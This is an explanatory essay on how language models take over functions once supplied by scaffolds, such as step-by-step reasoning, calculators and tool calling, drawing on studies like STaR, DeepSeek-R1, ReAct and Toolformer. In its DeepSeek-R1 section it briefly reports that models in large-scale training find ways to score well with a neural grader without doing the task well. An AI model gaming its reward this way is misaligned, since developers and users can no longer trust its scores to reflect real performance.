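# How language models absorb the functions of their scaffolds, and what this means for claims about their limits

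## What is a scaffold, and what would it mean for a model to absorb one?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one small piece at a time. A scaffold, or harness, is ordinary software that people build around a model to help it do things that a single run of text generation does badly or not at all, such as looking up a fact, running a calculation, checking a draft, or keeping a long job going. Scaffolds first supplied many of these functions, and developers then trained later models to perform some of them with less outside help. Absorption here means that a later model does by itself, as a result of training, what part of a scaffold did for an earlier one.

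### Basic terms

Language models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's weights, and training adjusts them over a vast number of examples. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3 model, where "picture" is one token and "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic". The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so anything new has to reach it through the context, which is the text, in tokens, available to it when it generates the next token. A prompt is the input that a user or a program submits. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens on which the model conditions at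 each step.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from enormous quantities of data. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In the older form, the student copies text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supervises it. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) calls this method a core component of post-training. The teacher can be a model running inside a scaffold, so distillation is one obvious way a scaffold's behaviour could end up in a student's weights.

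### The bare model and what surrounds it

A bare model is the trained weights run with a plain prompt and ordinary text generation, without outside tools, loops or memory. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, calls it repeatedly, runs its tools, stores its state or checks its output. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses M for the model, A for any algorithm that can call M, and A[M] for the resulting system. Rewriting a prompt or adding a tool changes A but not M. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents, which are systems that work through a task in steps. In that paper, the scaffold is the fixed, non-weight part of the agent, such as the standing instructions and the code that routes tool requests or extracts an answer.

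Scaffolds do many jobs. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results from a public index called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, list roughly these:

- giving the model tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a search engine
- managing the context window, including the choice of documents to put in it and the way to shorten a long session
- storing material outside the window and removing it when it is no longer useful
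- prompting, from general instructions to written guides for a particular kind of task
- calling other models
- sampling several answers and combining them, for instance by majority vote
- asking for a reflection, a summary or a critique before the final answer

Most of these scaffold functions combine a control policy with an external resource. The control policy is the set of decisions about when and how to use a step or tool. An external resource is something the model uses but does not contain, such as a search index, a code interpreter or a file store. Self-critique is almost entirely control policy, since the critic can be the same model. Web search also needs an index of the web, however good the decisions about searching become.

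Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) states the central expectation in this subject, which is that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in making this claim. Checking it requires being clear about what it means for a function to move from the scaffold into the model.

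### One multiplication, three arrangements

A question might require the product 4,817 × 2,936, which is 14,142,712. In the simplest scaffold, a programmer writes code that detects the multiplication, sends the two numbers to a calculator and pastes the product into the prompt. The model only has to copy the product into its answer. Both the control policy and the calculator are outside the model.

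Training can move the control policy into the model while the resource stays outside it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using 8,500 grade-school problems. Their models often miscalculated, so they inserted annotations into the training solutions, each one an arithmetic expression in double angle brackets followed by its result. The trained models then generated such annotations themselves, and at test time a real calculator supplied each result in place of the model's own continuation. For the product above, the model would write the two numbers and an equals sign, and the calculator would supply the eight digits. The model now chose when to calculate and with which numbers, but the calculator still did the multiplication. Anthropic describes a current counterpart in which its Claude models write code that calls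 tools and filters their results. The model now makes a decision that the harness used to make, but the code still runs in an outside environment.

A stronger change occurs when the model does the multiplication too. It can do this by writing out 4,817 × 6, then 4,817 × 30, and so on, and adding the partial products. Writing out the steps can improve accuracy considerably. In the study by Cobbe and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution and 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer, though the answer-only version also had no steps where the calculator could supply results. Today's reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, extend this approach.

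The other way is for the model to absorb the function into its weights and show no working. GPT-2 Medium, a small and now old model, got 2% of five-digit by five-digit products right under ordinary training without written steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) raised that to 96% by training the model to do the intermediate work internally. In the same paper, the smaller GPT-2 Small got 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones, perhaps because it had too few layers for the intermediate calculations. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) instead removed the written steps gradually during training and reached 99% on nine-digit numbers.

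Success at multiplication also depended on the training method. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that standard fine-tuning left models of two to twelve layers below 1% accuracy on four-digit products. A two-layer model that had failed completely reached 99% after one addition to its training, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*. All these results come from training aimed at the task, so they show that weights can hold the function but not that general post-training puts it there.

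In the remaining arrangement, a provider installs the calculator on its own servers without training the model. The calculator sits behind the provider's API, the interface through which other programs send prompts and receive answers. A customer who submits "4817 × 2936" without a scaffold of their own gets the right product back, just as they would from a model that had learned to multiply. This is relocation rather than absorption, because the model's weights have not changed. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models from systems, calling GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that combines several models with web access and other components. Anyone who tests such a system is measuring A[M], even if they wrote none of A, and this complicates some disputes over benchmarks.

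Some designs fall between these categories. *IGC* (2025) builds a calculator module into the network. Training teaches one part of the network to pass the right numbers to the calculator and another part to use the result, but the calculator is fixed code that training does not change. Because the model has not learned the arithmetic, the design is closer in terms of absorption to the annotated calculator of 2021 than to GPT-2 multiplying in its weights.

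### A test for absorption

The scaffold gain of a component is the model's score with the component minus its score without it:

G = S(with) − S(without)

The model, the tasks and the budget (tokens, model calls or time) have to be the same on both sides of the comparison. A majority vote over twenty answers will usually beat a single answer, partly because it uses twenty times the computation. *Mingbird* (2026), a study of a harness for small models that run on a personal computer, fixes budgets across the conditions it compares. It also cites a comparison by Starace in which switching among three scaffolds changed the same model's score by up to 28 points.

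Scaffolds can also produce large gains on recent models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 across four benchmarks when called directly, and automatically built scaffolds added 0.275 on average.

The measured benefit of a scaffold depends on what counts as running the model without it. Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds with a general-purpose one that already had tools, and they note that many of them would look far better against a baseline that allowed no tool calls. Hebbar and colleagues report a 36.5-point improvement from harness revisions on a test of classifying Chinese criminal charges. They started from a model already in a scaffold, so the figure is the difference between two scaffolds and is little guide to how the bare model performs.

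Three conditions together indicate that a later model has absorbed a component used with an earlier one: the gain from adding the component has fallen towards zero in the later model, the later model alone scores at least as well as the earlier model did with the component, and the later model's score is not near the maximum. The figures in this table are invented percentages of problems solved, chosen to show why all three conditions are necessary.

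| Invented case | Earlier model alone | Earlier model with component | Later model alone | Later model with component | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption indicated | 40 | 60 | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| Component no longer helps | 40 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Saturated benchmark | 40 | 60 | 98 | 99 | 1 |
| Same models as the row above, harder problems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 72 | 22 |

In the top row, the gain shrinks from 20 points to 1, the later model alone scores above 60, and there are still 30 points of room for any benefit from the component to show up. In the next case, the gain also vanishes, but the later model alone scores well below 60. The component has stopped working with this model, and the model has not taken over its function. Something like this could plausibly happen, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold change helped some models and hurt others on GAIA,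 a benchmark for agents.

The saturated benchmark is the more dangerous error because it looks like success. A model that scores 98% can gain at most two points from any component. On harder problems, the later model gains 22 points from the component, slightly more than the earlier model gained on the easy set.

Gundlach and colleagues deal with ceilings by converting scores to a logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction correct. This stretches differences near the top and bottom. The step from 40% to 60% is 0.81 on that scale, the step from 70% to 71% is about 0.05, and the step from 98% to 99% is about 0.70, because it halves the remaining errors. On this scale, the gain in the saturated case is therefore nearly as large as the original one. But on a test of a hundred questions, the difference between 98% and 99% is a single question, and at 100% the logit has no finite value,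 so using harder problems is the better remedy.

Some models have reached the ceiling of an informal multiplication test. *LLM Mental Math* sets seven products, from 12 × 12 up to a pair of nine-digit numbers, five times each. In an earlier run, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, the best models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, missed only the nine-digit product. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had scored 35 out of 35. A calculator cannot improve on that score, which could equally come from written working, multiplication in the weights or a tool on the provider's side.

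A tester also has to specify exactly which component is being removed. For a model with the training that Cobbe and colleagues used, removing a programmer's rule about when to calculate might not lower the score, while removing the calculator could lower it a great deal. That model would pass the test for deciding when to calculate but fail it for arithmetic. Relocation can also invalidate the test. A customer who adds a calculator to a service that already runs one will measure a gain near zero at a high score, so the "without" condition is valid only if the provider's own tools are switched off.

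Even a clean pass is indirect evidence, because later models usually differ from earlier ones in size and data as well as in the training being studied. Gai and colleagues ran a more direct test by training student models on records of what a scaffolded model did. Students the same size as the model inside the scaffold did worse than the full system. Larger students closed the gap, and on an arithmetic task, so did students that wrote out longer reasoning. A later model may therefore do without a scaffold partly because it is bigger.

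### What a claim about a bare model describes

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February 2026, says in the present tense that language models "quickly fail in arithmetic as operands increase", citing studies from 2023 and 2024. The three perfect scores on products of up to nine digits came four months later. In October, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications and found overall accuracy between 25% and 61%. The prompt contained only the multiplication, and the models could generate at most ten tokens, which left little room for written working. The paper adds that commercial models have improved and often use tools for larger calculations.

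These findings can all be true, because they concern different weights, with different amounts of working space and possibly different software around them. The claim "language models cannot multiply large numbers" leaves out these differences. If models seldom absorb scaffold functions, a bare model's failures are a fairly stable guide to what such models lack. If absorption is common, the next model may do the same task unaided, and it is unclear whether a claim about a bare model describes language models in general, one generation of them, or the test conditions.

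## How did step-by-step reasoning move from the prompt into training?

Step-by-step reasoning is the easiest scaffold function to trace into the model because it needs no external resource such as a search index or calculator. In 2022, its scaffold was a few lines of text in the prompt. Many later models write out their steps without those lines, and several teams have measured how much the lines still help.

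*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes three phases that moved explicit reasoning deeper into the model, starting with prompting, though researchers were already training models to write out steps before prompting for them became common.

### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompts

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of computation before each token. If it has to answer immediately, it gets no more working time for a long sum than for a short one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text showed 9 + 7 giving 6 with 1 to carry, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8. The models were trained to add numbers of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models trained without the scratchpad failed completely, while models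 trained with it improved as their size increased.

Nye and colleagues also tried putting the steps in the prompt. With four worked examples, a model with 137 billion parameters (weights) evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly. Training worked better, even on a much smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 50.7% after training with the scratchpad and 31.8% after training without it. But the scratchpad training required 10,000 polynomials with every step filled in. A program can produce those steps for polynomials, but someone usually has to write them for problems in ordinary language.

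Prompting avoided that expense. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of word problems. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked example it wrote out the subtraction and addition and correctly answered 9.

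Worked examples greatly improved results on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones, according to a table in Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that reasoning steps help only when they have content and come before the answer. When models were prompted to write a row of dots as long as the necessary equation before answering, they did about as well as with an ordinary prompt, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. They also did about as well as with an ordinary prompt when they gave their reasoning after the answer. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical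 steps that lowered their scores.

Kojima and colleagues then found that the examples were not essential. Their scaffold added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. It then called the model again with that reasoning and a phrase asking for the final answer, and extracted the number from the reply. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight worked examples, the same model reached 48.7%.

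The phrase did not help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model's score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. *To CoT or Not to CoT*, which reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models, found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. Most of the evidence about how models absorb step-by-step reasoning also comes from those subjects.

### Turning prompted reasoning into training data

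A prompt has to be present every time the model runs. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used one to generate training data instead, so that a few worked examples could stand in for thousands of handwritten ones. For CommonsenseQA, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Put ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model write reasoning and an answer for each of the 9,741 training questions.
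2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the right answer as a hint and ask again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint, so that the training text looks as though the model had no help.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to the first step with the newly trained model, and stop when scores level off.

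Without the hints, the model learns only from questions it can already answer, so it stops improving when it fails to solve any new ones. When a hint gives it the answer, it can often work backwards to a usable explanation.

Zelikman and colleagues applied this to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt and no further training, GPT-J scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA. STaR raised its score to 72.5%, or 68.8% without the hints. Training GPT-J to give answers alone reached only 60.0%. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% when it was also trained to give answers alone.

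On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1% with worked examples in the prompt and 3.0% without them, which fits the size threshold that Wei and colleagues found. After STaR, it scored 10.7%. That is still poor, but it shows that a model too small to benefit from step-by-step prompting could benefit from training on step-by-step reasoning.

The method checks only the answer, and a random guess on a five-option question is right one time in five, so some bad reasoning gets into the training data. The model also has to get some answers right at the start. The smaller GPT-2 could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

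### Reinforcement learning: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers later used reinforcement learning directly and on a much larger scale. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 (2024) with introducing long reasoning trained this way, and DeepSeek-R1 with bringing it to models whose weights anyone can download.

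DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In its R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek started with a model fresh from pre-training and used no worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program gave each response an accuracy reward if its answer matched a known solution or its code passed tests, and a format reward of equal weight if the reasoning was inside the required tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because models in large-scale training tend to find ways to score well with such a grader without doing the task well.

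The training then compares each response with the others in its group. The advantage of response i, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose there are four responses instead of 16, each reward is worth one point, and all four responses use the tags but only one has the right answer. The total rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a right response gets a larger advantage when right responses are rarer. This method also makes wrong answers less likely, whereas STaR discards them. Other parts of the formula keep each update small and penalise drift from a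 reference copy of the model.

If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage has a numerator of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. R1-Zero therefore had trouble learning from problems it never solved, as STaR does without hints.

R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew much longer and began to include behaviour such as re-checking earlier steps, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting.

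Part of the scaffold remained. Every training question came in a template stating that the assistant reasons before answering, so R1-Zero still had an instruction to reason first, but no examples of how to do it. An external majority vote over several of the model's answers also still helped, raising the AIME score to 86.7%, though it used more compute.

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek trained on thousands of readable examples before the reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

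### What became of the prompt

If later models have absorbed step-by-step reasoning, asking for it should make little difference to them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025) with eight models and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times under each condition, because a model's answer can change between runs. Asking models without built-in reasoning to think step by step modestly improved their average scores but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained only marginally, and their responses took 20% to 80% longer.

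In a 2026 follow-up, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues found that worked examples can now hurt performance. They tested three models from 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 are general-purpose models, of which Qwen2.5 has the stronger reasoning scores, and Mathstral specializes in multi-step mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The middle column shows the best result for any number of worked examples from the GSM8K training set.

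| Model | Problem only | Best with worked examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 87.6 | 90.9 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

Worked examples raised Llama's score by 13 points but lowered Mathstral's by almost 10. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model that already writes good solutions, because it also has to imitate someone else's style and format. One of their comparisons supports this, since when the examples were Mathstral's own solutions, it scored up to 83.6%, almost the same as with no examples.

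The short phrase added 30.3 points to text-davinci-002's score in 2022, but it adds only 2.3 points each for Qwen and Mathstral. The gain also shrank on the logit scale that Gundlach and colleagues use, from 1.78 to about 0.2, so a ceiling does not explain the drop. Given only the problem, both newer models score far above the 40.7% that text-davinci-002 reached with the phrase, and they still have room to improve. By the three conditions for absorption, they have therefore taken over most of what the phrase used to do. The comparison does not show which part of their training was responsible, because they differ from the 2022 model in many other ways.

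These results also affect what published scores mean. The 77.1% reported in Mathstral's original release came from a test with worked examples, and it understates what the model can do with the problem alone. Answer-checking code can distort a score far more, by measuring a model's formatting instead of its mathematics. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched for its answer after a particular string of symbols, and 86.9% when a second prompt was used to get the final number.

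### Did reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

DeepSeek presents R1-Zero as a model that developed new reasoning strategies through reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that such training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Their evidence relies on pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. If a base model, meaning the model before this training, solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

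Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt. When each model had tens or hundreds of attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer, the original models caught up and then overtook the trained ones. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

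More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

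This is good evidence that single attempts understate what a base model's weights can produce. The training still matters, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the 256 candidates is right. A user who does not know the answer would need a scaffold to generate the candidates and a reliable checker to choose between them. The trained model often answers correctly on its first attempt, so it replaces part of that scaffold, whether or not the base model could already produce the solutions.

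In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes that kind of step more likely when added to the base model's internal activity. They then ran the two models side by side and steered the base model only where the two would generate different next tokens. At those points, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add, and the base model generated the token.

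Venhoff and colleagues steered a 32-billion-parameter base model with guidance from each of two reasoning models built on it. The base model alone solved about 69% of GSM8K. Guidance from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which itself solved 97.2%, raised the base model's score to 95.5%. Guidance from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which solved 97.6%, raised it only to 78.4%. On average, steering closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, and 11% when it had been distilled. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation can teach it new ones.

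The evidence for this is strongest on easy problems. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on two sets of harder mathematics problems, so much of what they learned remains unexplained. The base model also had help from the trained model, which determined how to steer it each time the two disagreed. Control tests make it unlikely that the steering simply fed in answers. Recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when Venhoff and colleagues applied a randomly chosen kind of step instead of the right one. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could partly reflect a weakness in their method of finding the vectors.

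Yue and colleagues reach a similar view of distillation. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. A teacher's traces can contain solutions that the student would essentially never produce, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts.

Longer or better-organised reinforcement learning might still get past this limit. When Yue and colleagues had the model write 32 responses per question during training instead of 8, its results at large k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it. They leave open what effect much larger training runs would have. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, meaning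 a planned sequence of training problems.

Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic experiments show, on a small scale, a plausible way for this to work. GPT-J began with an accuracy below 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones, even with worked examples. When trained without hints, it learned in stages, generally doing badly on sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter. Each stage made success possible at the next, so the model could eventually learn from problems it had almost never solved at the start. When training also included hints, it reached 89.5% overall on sums of one to five digits. Zelikman and colleagues did not give the original GPT-J hundreds of attempts at each sum, so the result does not refute Yue and colleagues. But it shows why a base model's initial success rate need not limit what it can learn over a long training run.

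### Each answer still has to pay for its reasoning

Training has removed most of the need to ask for steps, but the model still has to write them. R1-Zero's traces run from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Partway through training, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped at that point. Some of the improvement in R1-Zero's AIME score therefore comes from extra computation that whoever runs the model must pay for on every question. A 5,000-token trace requires generating a hundred times as many tokens as a 50-token answer.

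R1-Zero absorbed the control policy but still writes out its working in the context, unlike the GPT-2 models that learned to multiply without showing any. A tight cap on output, like the ten tokens that Bolton and colleagues allowed, would remove most of the space for that working.

Some developers have given users back some control over when a model reasons step by step. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has a switch that turns extended reasoning on or off, so the person or program calling the model can decide whether a question is worth the extra computation.

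## How did tool calling move from wrapper code into training?

Step-by-step reasoning needs only text that the model generates, but a tool call also needs a program outside the model to carry it out. In 2022, the wrapper around the model did much more than run the tool. A typical wrapper worked roughly like this:

1. Describe the tools in the prompt, usually with examples of how to call them.
2. Let the model generate text, and search that text for a command.
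3. Run the command.
4. Paste the result into the context and let the model continue.
5. If the command is malformed, ask the model to try again.

Developers have since trained models to do much of the wrapper code's work, including deciding when to call a tool, what to send it and how to respond to an error. The command still runs outside the model.

### Routers and prompted loops

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design from AI21 Labs in which a router sends each input to the most suitable module, such as a language model, a calculator or a database. The router is itself a neural network. If it picks the calculator, it also has to extract the right numbers and operation from the user's sentence.

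Examples in the prompt did not make this extraction reliable. When sums contained numbers written as words, a model with ten examples in its prompt got 62% right for four-digit numbers and none for nine-digit ones. Prompt tuning raised these figures to 95% and 98%. This method trains a short sequence of artificial tokens placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is between writing a prompt and training the model. Even then, the system failed on some new phrasings. After training on questions with one operation, it got only about 1% right when asked for the sum of one number and the product of two others. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so every error came from sending it the wrong numbers or operations.

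Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, used a prompt instead of a router. They gave PaLM a few handwritten examples in which thoughts alternate with commands. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it or finish with an answer. This is a shortened version of one of the six examples in the prompt, which asks whose name inspired that of Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*:

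| Thought | Command | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| I need to find Milhouse's namesake. | search[Milhouse] | Milhouse is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*. |
| This doesn't mention the namesake. | lookup[named after] | The namesake is President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
| The answer is Richard Nixon. | finish[Richard Nixon] | |

The prompted loop had mixed results. It answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 29.4% that PaLM got with chain-of-thought examples and no access to Wikipedia. In a sample of its wrong answers, 47% came from reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and commands, and 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, its best prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. But *On the Brittle Foundations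 of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success on such tasks to the close similarity between the examples and the test problems, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affected performance.

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 successful traces from the loop. With prompting alone, both models did worse using ReAct than using any of the other three methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct became the best of the four, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the methods. As with STaR, models too small to benefit from examples in a prompt could learn the behaviour through training.

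### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained GPT-J to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. Their method needed only a few handwritten examples for each tool, because the model generated the rest of its own training data:

1. Show the model examples of text with tool calls written into it, and have it add candidate calls to ordinary web pages. By default, it samples up to five calls at each of up to five positions where it gives a probability of more than 5% to starting one.
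2. Run every candidate call.
3. Keep a call only if its result makes the text that follows easier to predict.
4. Insert the remaining calls and their results into the pages, and fine-tune the model on them.

The filter in step 3 uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a call at position i, the loss is

L_i(z) = −Σ_{j≥i} w_{j−i} ln p(x_j | z, x_1, …, x_{j−1})

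Here x_j is the j-th token on the page and z is any extra text placed in front of it. The weights w add up to 1 and give the most importance to the token right after the call, falling to zero after five tokens. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two other losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The method keeps the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

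The threshold τ is 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and translator.

One page gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometers. Just before the number, the model generated a candidate call to the question-answering system for the river's length, and the system returned "6,853 km". To illustrate the scoring with invented probabilities, suppose the model gives each of the next five tokens a probability of 0.1 with no call, 0.08 with the question alone and 0.8 with the question and answer. The losses are 2.30, 2.53 and 0.22. L⁻ is the lower of the first two, so the difference is 2.30 − 0.22 = 2.08, and the method keeps the call. Schick and colleagues report the same score, 2.08, for the actual call. On another page, which contained "85 patients (23%)", the model generated a candidate call to divide 85 by 23. The result did not help predict the next words, and the call scored −0.02,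 well below the threshold.

At test time, the prompt did not describe the tools or show how to call them. Schick and colleagues also tested the trained model with tool calls blocked, to separate what training had put into the weights from what the tools supplied. On ASDiv, a set of math word problems, the original GPT-J solved 7.5%. The trained model solved 14.8% with calls blocked and 40.4% with calls allowed, so access to tools, almost always the calculator, added 25.6 points. The much larger GPT-3 solved 14.0%. Schick and colleagues suspect that the trained model did better than the original without tools because its training data included many calculations with their results. If so, the model learned a little arithmetic as well as when to use a calculator.

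Part of the decision to call a tool remained in the code that generated the text. Schick and colleagues had this code start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if it was not the most likely. On a set of general-knowledge questions, this raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 8.5% to 100%, and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%. The model could not use one tool's output as another's input or refine a poor search, because its training data contained only independent calls.

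### Function calling and reinforcement learning

Toolformer learned to use five tools, but developers wanted to connect models to their own functions. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its API. A developer sends a schema with each function's name, purpose and arguments in JSON, a structured text format. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model so that it can respond with a function name and arguments, also in JSON. The developer's program then runs the function and returns the result. The wrapper still describes the tools, but it no longer has to search free-form text for a command.

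Other developers used fine-tuning for this. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agents, lists Gorilla, ToolLLM and APIGen, all from 2024, among the methods that trained models to call unfamiliar functions. Reliable calls matter more as tasks get longer. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a failure.

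Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to copy other people's decisions about when to use a tool, whereas reinforcement learning lets it try its own. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use a code interpreter. They first took written solutions to math problems, replaced some of the manual calculations with code and its output, and fine-tuned the model on the result. During reinforcement learning, the wrapper paused generation whenever the model finished a piece of code, ran the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and added the output or error message to the context. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with nothing extra for using code or for code that ran.

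| Version of the Qwen2.5 model | Interpreter at test time | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | no | 26.7% |
| Text-only reinforcement learning | no | 40.0% |
| Fine-tuned on solutions with code | yes | 40.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with code | yes | 67.0% |

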